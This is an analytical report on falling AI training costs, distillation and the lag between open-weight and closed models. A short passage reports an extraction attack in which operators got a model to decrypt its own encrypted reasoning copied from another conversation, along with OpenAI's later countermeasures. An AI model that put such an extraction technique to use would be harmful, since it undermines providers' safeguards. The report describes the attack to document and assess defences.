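Anson Ho, the first author of the studies that produced the estimates of 3 and 6, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. His best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He concedes that his earlier model assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the model estimated. Ho still thinks "several times a year" is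 reasonable, because different methods all support it.

#### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Ho describes experimental evidence for the general idea, from a study that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude.

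This weakens the cost model in two ways. The formula holds g constant as a capability gets cheaper, but if the largest savings occur in the largest runs, each further fall is harder to achieve. A group with $1 million may then wait longer than the table shows. The measured rates may also overstate how often researchers discover anything new.

Byrnes (2026) develops the second point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with a hypothetical case in which developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only built larger models. If the Transformer's advantage were ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, Ho's 2024 method would report a further tenfold improvement over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer total perhaps a factor of ten, or roughly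 30% a year.

Byrnes accepts that training has become cheaper, but he attributes much of the fall to better data and some to software written for particular chips, where gains eventually reach a limit. He also suspects that some estimates count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its efficiency drops from 60% to 40% because the larger network is harder to manage, and its engineers get it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only that it has more chips. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and wrote the critique quickly, so his percentages are rough. His explanation of how scale can distort the measurements is stronger, since it rests on the same experiments that Ho discusses.

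The price of using models has also fallen by a factor of about 3 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the similarity as agreement between two kinds of evidence. Byrnes considers it a coincidence because he attributes the fall in price mostly to distillation.

### How much of the frontier's progress is algorithmic

On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With the same compute, algorithmic progress would have added about 0.3 points a year, a little over half of that gain.

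Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes a larger share of the growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents the company's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well its base models predict text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, he wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of that growth over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and some of these set new records. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run.

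This is direct evidence from a company that knows its own training runs, and it suggests that outsiders had been overestimating C. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the largest ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, in which case matching it would still take 10²⁶ even if newer methods are three times as efficient.

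*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by contrast, attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But it finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where developers are catching up.

The same study found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. A method that a developer keeps secret lowers only that developer's costs. At g = 6, a developer that needs 61 times as much compute as the leader would take 2.3 years to make up the difference, even with the same budget. We therefore can't infer from Kaplan's account of progress inside Anthropic how quickly an open-weight developer could make the same progress.

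The rate may also be changing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If training costs also began falling twice as fast, g would rise from 6 to 36 (6 squared), and the wait for a hundredfold fall would halve to 1.3 years. This is only an illustration, because METR was measuring one company's progress.

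### Retraining GPT-2

Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated that training the language model GPT-2 in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000, for 32 specialised chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. By early 2026, Karpathy could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, using a program called nanochat that runs for three hours on a machine with eight chips.

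That is a fall of about 600 times in seven years, or 2.5 times a year. Byrnes suggests how the factors might multiply:

| Source of the saving | Rough factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

He chose the factors, rather than measuring them, to show that the total is compatible with his account. The data factor is plausible because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat is trained on carefully selected educational text.

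Without the hardware factor, the cost falls only about 1.9-fold a year, far below most estimates for recent models. One reason may be scale, since the techniques that save the most in huge runs do little for a run that takes three hours. At the full rate of 2.5-fold a year, the cost of a $100 million model would take about five years to fall to $1 million. Some training costs have fallen faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, nearly a fourfold fall each year.

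### Cheaper for the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown use such examples to explain why cheaper training spreads capabilities without necessarily letting smaller developers draw level. In their model, a developer invests i dollars, hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance. Performance is therefore

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where fₕ stands for the hardware and fₐ for the algorithms. As both improve, the investment needed for any fixed performance falls, so more organisations can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that any fixed investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect, and the richest developers benefit from it as well.

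If one laboratory spends $100 million on training and another spends $1 million, with g at 6 for both, then a year later the smaller one can do what used to cost $6 million and the larger one can do what would have cost $600 million. The smaller laboratory is still 2.6 years behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. If the larger laboratory's compute grows at that rate and the smaller one's stays the same, the gap after a year is 500-fold, or about three and a half years.

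Leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Their advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, where programs have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. For a particular dangerous use, the access effect matters most, because the level of capability an attacker needs doesn't rise when the leaders improve. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, so limits on computing power would no longer work.

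Publishing the weights lets others use a model before they could afford to train an equal one. In the example, the laboratory with $1 million gets the model 2.6 years before it could have trained its own. The counterfactual advance could be much shorter, because an organisation with a budget between that laboratory's and the original developer's might have published an equal model sooner.

### Being able to afford a model is not the same as publishing it

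If some organisation with budget B were certain to train and publish an equal model as soon as it could afford one, the formula would set an upper limit on the advance, apart from the months that training takes. No organisation is certain to do this. Anthropic could probably afford to match any open-weight model on the market, so its waiting time under the formula is zero, but it keeps the Claude models closed. When several companies can already afford a model, the formula does little to predict when an equal one will be published.

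Developers also need more than the money for the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Pilz and colleagues add that large training runs are difficult engineering projects that need talented staff. A rival may be able to afford one successful run but not the failed attempts before it.

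The formula can also overestimate the wait. An organisation limited to the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would need a 17-fold gain in efficiency to match a model trained with 10²⁶. That takes 1.6 years at g = 6 and about a year at g = 16. Yet the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index in May 2026. The closed models may have used much less than 10²⁶ operations, or the open developers may have increased their budgets or learned from the closed models.

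Using these rates to estimate what would happen without a release is partly circular if the models behind them learned from earlier models. The catch-up analysis deliberately included distilled models, on the grounds that developers will use existing models to build new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out models known to be distilled, but it may have missed some because companies often don't say how they made their training data. Some of the measured fall in costs therefore probably happened because developers had already published weights that others could use. Other causes, such as cheaper chips and published research, would keep lowering costs without any open-weight releases.

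The resulting error is probably small for one unremarkable release, because every other open model would still be available. It could be much larger for a release that many later developers relied on, or for a rule that stopped open releases altogether. Suppose training costs are observed to fall by a factor of 6 each year, but would have fallen by a factor of 4 without the releases in question. Without those releases, a rival with a tenth of the necessary budget would need about 20 months to afford an equal model, but an analyst using the observed rate would predict about 15.

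## How other laboratories catch up

Developers of open-weight models are closer to the frontier than one would expect from their budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), combined. If training costs fall sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 15 months to catch up, but Epoch AI measured a lag of only about four months in May 2026.

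In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tries to explain how laboratories with less compute catch up. Such a laboratory can invent better methods, copy methods that others have invented, or train on the outputs of a stronger model. Only invention could put it ahead, and each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that laboratory more than it helps those with more compute.

### Inventing and copying methods

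A small budget can encourage invention. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A laboratory short of compute has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a leading laboratory loses far more if a huge training run fails.

But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. The richest companies can also outbid others for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho notes that Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. He guesses that the leading companies have the advantage in invention, if anyone does.

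Ho's most detailed case of copying is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its unveiling, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the general design. The team published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's full paper, so it could not have used that paper's details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took roughly half as much compute. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months, and Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the approach in about two weeks.

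None of these teams had the weights of the model they were copying. Seeing that something works can be enough to persuade others to spend money on it, and they can see that just as well from the launch of a closed model as from an open release.

Ho still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. The copier has to work out which details matter and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently aren't copying finished recipes. The leaders copy in return, especially from open models.

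In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect suggest that the compute gap may matter less than it seems. They point out that Chinese laboratories have few customers to serve, which leaves more chips free for training. They also believe these laboratories have got hold of many more restricted chips, through smuggling and data centres abroad. Lambert had expected the gap between open and closed models to widen, and he finds it hard to explain why it hasn't.

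### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation originally meant training a small model on a larger one's full set of probabilities for each next word. Customers of a closed model normally see only the words it produces, so they train on those, and most people now call this distillation too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train a new one. A developer can have the stronger model write practice problems and solutions, extract its step-by-step reasoning, use it to clean training data, or have it grade the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

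Ho considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how smaller laboratories keep up, though he calls the evidence patchy. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. The reduction is probably smaller across a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of its training, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's effect.

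He guesses that, overall, distillation reduces the compute a smaller laboratory needs several-fold but not tenfold. With the compute needed falling sixfold a year, a threefold saving would cut the 15-month wait to eight months, and a fivefold saving would cut it to between four and five. Distillation could therefore account for most of the catching up, but so could a compute gap much smaller than tenfold.

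A student model much smaller than its teacher cannot learn everything the teacher can do, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real work. Leading laboratories can also keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.

Lambert and Brand expect distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. A model can get a good start from another model's worked answers, but after that it has to learn from its own attempts. A large run may involve 20 to 40 million attempts, and paying a top closed model to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Lambert adds that researchers haven't found the strongest model to be the best teacher. The leading open dataset for fine-tuning on reasoning still consists of answers from QwQ-32B, a model he calls ancient, and attempts to do better with newer models have failed. He thinks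 distillation gains a laboratory a few months in a particular domain.

CNAS considers distillation much more important but concedes that nobody can measure its contribution precisely. To do so, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

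### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed public accusations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It said it had traced the accounts to the three companies with high confidence, partly through IP addresses and data attached to the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

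The three campaigns differed enormously in size. Ho uses an estimate from Lambert of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, which gives these rough totals:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, so MiniMax's total is very large. DeepSeek's total is small, though some of its requests were for especially useful material, such as written-out reasoning and grades for reinforcement learning. It may also have used outputs from other companies' models. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect model outputs. None of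 the three laboratories had publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Anthropic had first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before K3's release. Either interval makes it very unlikely that Moonshot pre-trained K3 on Fable's outputs, but it could still have fine-tuned K3 on them late in training, or used older Claude models earlier. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside experts objected to the lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright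 in a model's output. China insisted that its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in September. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. It also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5 could at most have helped with later versions under the same names. The advisory is stronger evidence that the companies collected a lot of data than that the data was decisive.

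Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture, including a new optimiser and new forms of attention. A developer can't copy an architecture from another model's answers, but it can train its own architecture on them, so Moonshot and its accusers could both be largely right.

### Countermeasures and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By autumn, the companies had begun to test this.

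On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign it first noticed on 1 July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators copied a model's encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. OpenAI counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence. It also fixed the flaw that the operators had used.

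In November, OpenAI announced stronger protection against attempts to extract its models' reasoning. In the company's own tests, these attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI also found that student models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries, so hiding the exact reasoning should make distillation less useful. However, companies can still buy other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

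Chinese developers released no major flagship model for two months after July, and some observers concluded that the countermeasures against distillation were working. In late October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The testing firm Artificial Analysis said the model would narrow the gap between the best open and closed models on its index from 12 points to 3. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) presents the release as the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

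The dates make this weak evidence. If Moonshot collected data in July, it had about three months to train on that data. OpenAI's strongest protection arrived only after K3.1 Pro, and until then more than half of the test attacks on its flagship succeeded. The two quiet months are equally weak evidence for the opposite view, because Chinese developers were still releasing smaller, faster models and many training runs take longer than two months. Models trained mainly on data gathered after November 2026 will be more informative. Lambert has already predicted, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), that changes to distillation would not determine the balance between open and closed models.

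### When a rival's model shows what would have happened

Suppose one developer publishes a model in January and another publishes an equal one in May. If the second developer learned from Claude or GPT, it would probably have finished in May anyway, so the January release advanced public capability by about four months. If the second developer trained on the January model, we can't use the May date to estimate when an equal model would have appeared without the January release.

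A laboratory that trains on a released model's outputs might have managed with a different model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained its open model Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Without K2.5, it could have used a DeepSeek or GLM model, perhaps with slightly worse results. How long developers would be delayed without a particular release therefore depends on how much better it is for generating training data than the next best model they can use.

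How laboratories catch up differs between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid other companies to train competing models on their outputs, so American developers that respect those terms have to learn from open models, and most of the best open models are Chinese. The Chinese laboratories accused of ignoring those terms have learned from both closed and open models, so withdrawing a strong open release would probably delay American followers more than Chinese ones. If countermeasures against training on closed models' outputs work, Chinese developers will have to rely on open models too, and each strong open release will bring forward more of the models that follow it.

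Outsiders can sometimes tell from dates whether a later model was developed independently of an earlier one, especially when the gap is short. Kimi K2.6 came out thirteen days after GLM-5.1, far too soon for Moonshot to have trained a new base model using GLM-5.1. A gap of three or four months is ambiguous, and fine-tuning can happen quickly, as MiniMax's change of target within a day suggests. It would help if developers published when they finished pre-training and when they collected their fine-tuning data.

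Published methods can show more about what a laboratory borrowed. The RoseTTAFold paper came out on the same day as the details it might have copied, and Thinking Machines' use of Kimi data is documented. When a developer doesn't explain where its synthetic data came from, the model's style may offer a clue. Ho describes a technique that compares the words and phrases different models overuse, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. He isn't sure how much weight to give it. Brand says that models acquire their style during fine-tuning, which is why some introduce themselves as Claude. This is a sign of borrowed data, but a poor guide to how much the data improved the model's abilities.

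A plan announced before the first release is also good evidence, particularly if it includes the model's size, a release date and a commitment to publish the weights. Many developers make no such commitment, or make one and later change their minds.

### The decision to publish

Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Even if Baidu had trained ERNIE 4.5 without any help from DeepSeek, its release would not have been independent of R1, because without R1 the model might have stayed closed.

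Meta's plans for releasing open-weight models have changed in ways that its ability to train them would not have predicted. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In 2025 the company reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open-weight model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one, and in 2026 its next model, Avocado, was also reported to be closed. By April 2026 Meta was planning to offer open versions "eventually".

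Alibaba has released the weights of most of its Qwen models since mid-2024 but kept the best ones closed, and in early 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that the company was becoming more closed. In July Alibaba announced that its next big model would be open-weight, which Lambert called a big change. Licence terms, which a company building on a model can't safely ignore, have also changed. MiniMax's have become more restrictive, while Tencent replaced terms that had excluded users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea with the permissive Apache licence.

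Lambert thinks money will largely decide which laboratories keep publishing models. In mid-2026 he expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to have trouble getting funding as early as the end of that year, and he expected this to affect their models three to nine months later. Governments may also intervene. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping committed China to openness in AI, but Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models.

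A common cause like this can greatly increase the expected effect of a single release. Suppose five laboratories each have an 80% chance of publishing an equal model within six months. If they decide independently, the chance that none does is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 10% chance that their government stops all five, the chance that none publishes rises to just over 1 in 10.

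## How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates published in 2026 put open-weight models about two to ten months behind the closed frontier. Estimates vary widely even for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about two months behind on one widely used index and eight months behind in tests by the US government. The estimates differ mostly because researchers choose different tests and measure the delay between different start and end points.

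### Lags on a capability index

Epoch AI has twice used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025, it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores since January 2023 as two lines over time and averaged the horizontal distance between them. The average lag was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), and Epoch AI rounded this down to three months for its headline figure.

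In May 2026, Epoch AI instead measured the lag for each day of the year. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The best closed model was also 8 points ahead on average, which corresponds to software tasks about three times as long if five points still mean a doubling. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

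"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those re-estimates. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate would raise the 2026 lag from four months to six. Under a similar allowance in the 2025 study, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B counted as level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about seven weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

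Raschka makes no such allowance. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a closed model on the market had matched or beaten its score. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which the company's *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate, so it uses the same kind of exam statistics as Epoch AI's index.

| Open-weight model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
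|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag behind closed models grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by 3 December 2026, 29 days later, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. Averaging the lag over every day, as Epoch AI did in 2026, therefore gives a higher figure than averaging it over release days alone.

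The measured lag also depends on which closed model is the starting point. On Epoch AI's index, Raschka's rule would put Kimi K2.6 five months behind, counting from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model at least as good. Counting from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 narrowly beats, would give a lag of more than eight months.

### Counting thresholds

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the lag on each one separately. For most benchmarks, the researchers set thresholds at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each of those.

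Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the first model recorded as passing a threshold may not have been the first that could. The researchers dropped a gap if an untested model would probably have changed it significantly. They used Claude Opus 4.7 for the initial judgements and overruled some of them, always to keep a gap it had rejected. If the same two models set the gap at several thresholds of one benchmark, the researchers counted it once.

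The researchers plotted the remaining gaps, about 110 of them, on a timeline and drew one smoothed curve for the nine public benchmarks and another for the eight private ones, whose questions are meant to stay secret. At the end of the timeline, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

This method tends to produce longer lags than Raschka's even from identical scores, because one release can close several gaps of different ages. Kimi K2.6, for example, was the first open-weight model to pass both 150 and 151 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had reached 150 more than eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151 five months earlier. With a threshold at every whole point, the threshold method would record both gaps, while Raschka's would record only the five-month gap.

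#### Looking back and looking forward

The researchers had to decide whether to date each completed gap by its start or its end. For example, the 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 could count as the gap for September 2024 or for January 2025.

They chose the later date, which makes the measurement backward-looking. It shows how far back one has to go to find closed models as good as today's best open-weight ones. A forward-looking measurement would show how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed ones. That is often more useful, but nobody can measure it until open-weight models have caught up.

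Dating gaps by the closed model's release would also distort the trend. Suppose closed models pass two thresholds in January, and open-weight models reach one in April but haven't reached the other by December. An analyst in December could record only the three-month gap for January, so recent gaps would look short because the longer ones haven't ended yet. Backward dating avoids this, but a sudden jump by a closed developer doesn't show up until an open-weight model has matched it.

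#### Biases in both directions

The researchers list several reasons why their figures could be wrong. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to be lucky, which makes the gap look longer. Some of the scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the models' own developers. When the researchers had AI audit the sources of the scores, only six of the 17 benchmarks clearly had one independent evaluator testing every model in a comparable way.

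Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to store data, to keep their questions secret. Bugs in these companies' setups can slightly lower a model's performance, and the tester may not notice. This would make the measured gap longer, mainly on private benchmarks.

Some of the private benchmarks aren't fully private. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testing closed models on the ARC-AGI puzzles means sending the questions to their developers. If this raised the closed models' scores, they passed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the measured gap longer.

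The main bias in public benchmarks probably makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, because their developers may leave some test questions in the training data or train specifically for the tests. The researchers suspect that this also happens, to a lesser extent, on private benchmarks. They speculate that the gap in real work is larger than the gap on either kind of benchmark, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

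The public and private benchmarks also test different skills, so the gap on the private ones isn't necessarily the true gap. All three benchmarks in the researchers' "reasoning" category, where the gap is largest, are private, so their data can't separate the effect of keeping a benchmark private from the effect of what it tests.

### Are open models catching up faster?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They chose a separate set of benchmarks for each era because models eventually master any benchmark. They scaled the scores so that the best result in each era was 100, averaged them with equal weights, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model.

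In the first era, the closed model to match was GPT-3.5 Turbo, launched in March 2023, which had a composite score of 75.7. Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near it, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July 2024 with a score of 86, after about 17 months. The reasoning era began with o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 came within 12.1 points of it, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

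In the 17-benchmark analysis, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had been growing since.

Much of the conflict depends on whether the original DeepSeek-R1 had caught up with o1-preview. Raschka's 130 days and the 4.3 months in the threshold data both measure the time between these two models. If R1's release in January 2025 counts as catching up, the sequence is 17 months, then 4.3, then 4.8, and the halving stops after the first step. Cloutier and colleagues get their 8.5 months by counting the May update as the model that caught up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, no open-weight model, including the May update, had matched o1's advance after 11 months.

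The last step is also uncertain. Cloutier and colleagues also measured how long an open model took to pass GPT-5.2, a second model from the agentic era that did better than Opus 4.5 on their own tests. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 passed it after six months, about 30% less than 8.5 months. With only three eras, changing one starting model can change whether the lag appears to halve.

An open model can catch up with the model that opened an era and still trail the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a frontier model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era.

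The trend in the lag also depends on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied a rule like Raschka's to the 23 open-weight models that had set a record on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index by June 2026. The widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and the gaps in 2026 were about 2 to 3.5 months. DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, but the lag shrinks dramatically if the trend starts at V3 and may grow if it starts at R1.

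Raschka's figures don't show a steady trend in either direction. The 17-benchmark analysis predates Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so the growing gap it found may no longer hold, but Amazon Ergo's 175-day lag is both the longest and the most recent in the table. Extrapolation has already failed once, in mid-2026, when Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a straight line through the shrinking lags on the Intelligence Index and predicted that the lag would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days that day, though on a different index from the Intelligence Index's publisher.

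### One model, several lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how the estimated gap depends on the choice of benchmarks. yaroslavvb found it 2.2 months behind closed models, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was also about two months behind, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it eight months behind, at about the level of GPT-5.

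CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results and included two whose questions are not public. These are four of the nine:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

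The three models score close together on the public science and mathematics questions, partly because all three are near the maximum score. Their scores differ clearly on the private tests. CAISI combined the results using exam statistics like those behind Epoch AI's index, which gave V4 Pro a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success on a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high as V4 Pro's.

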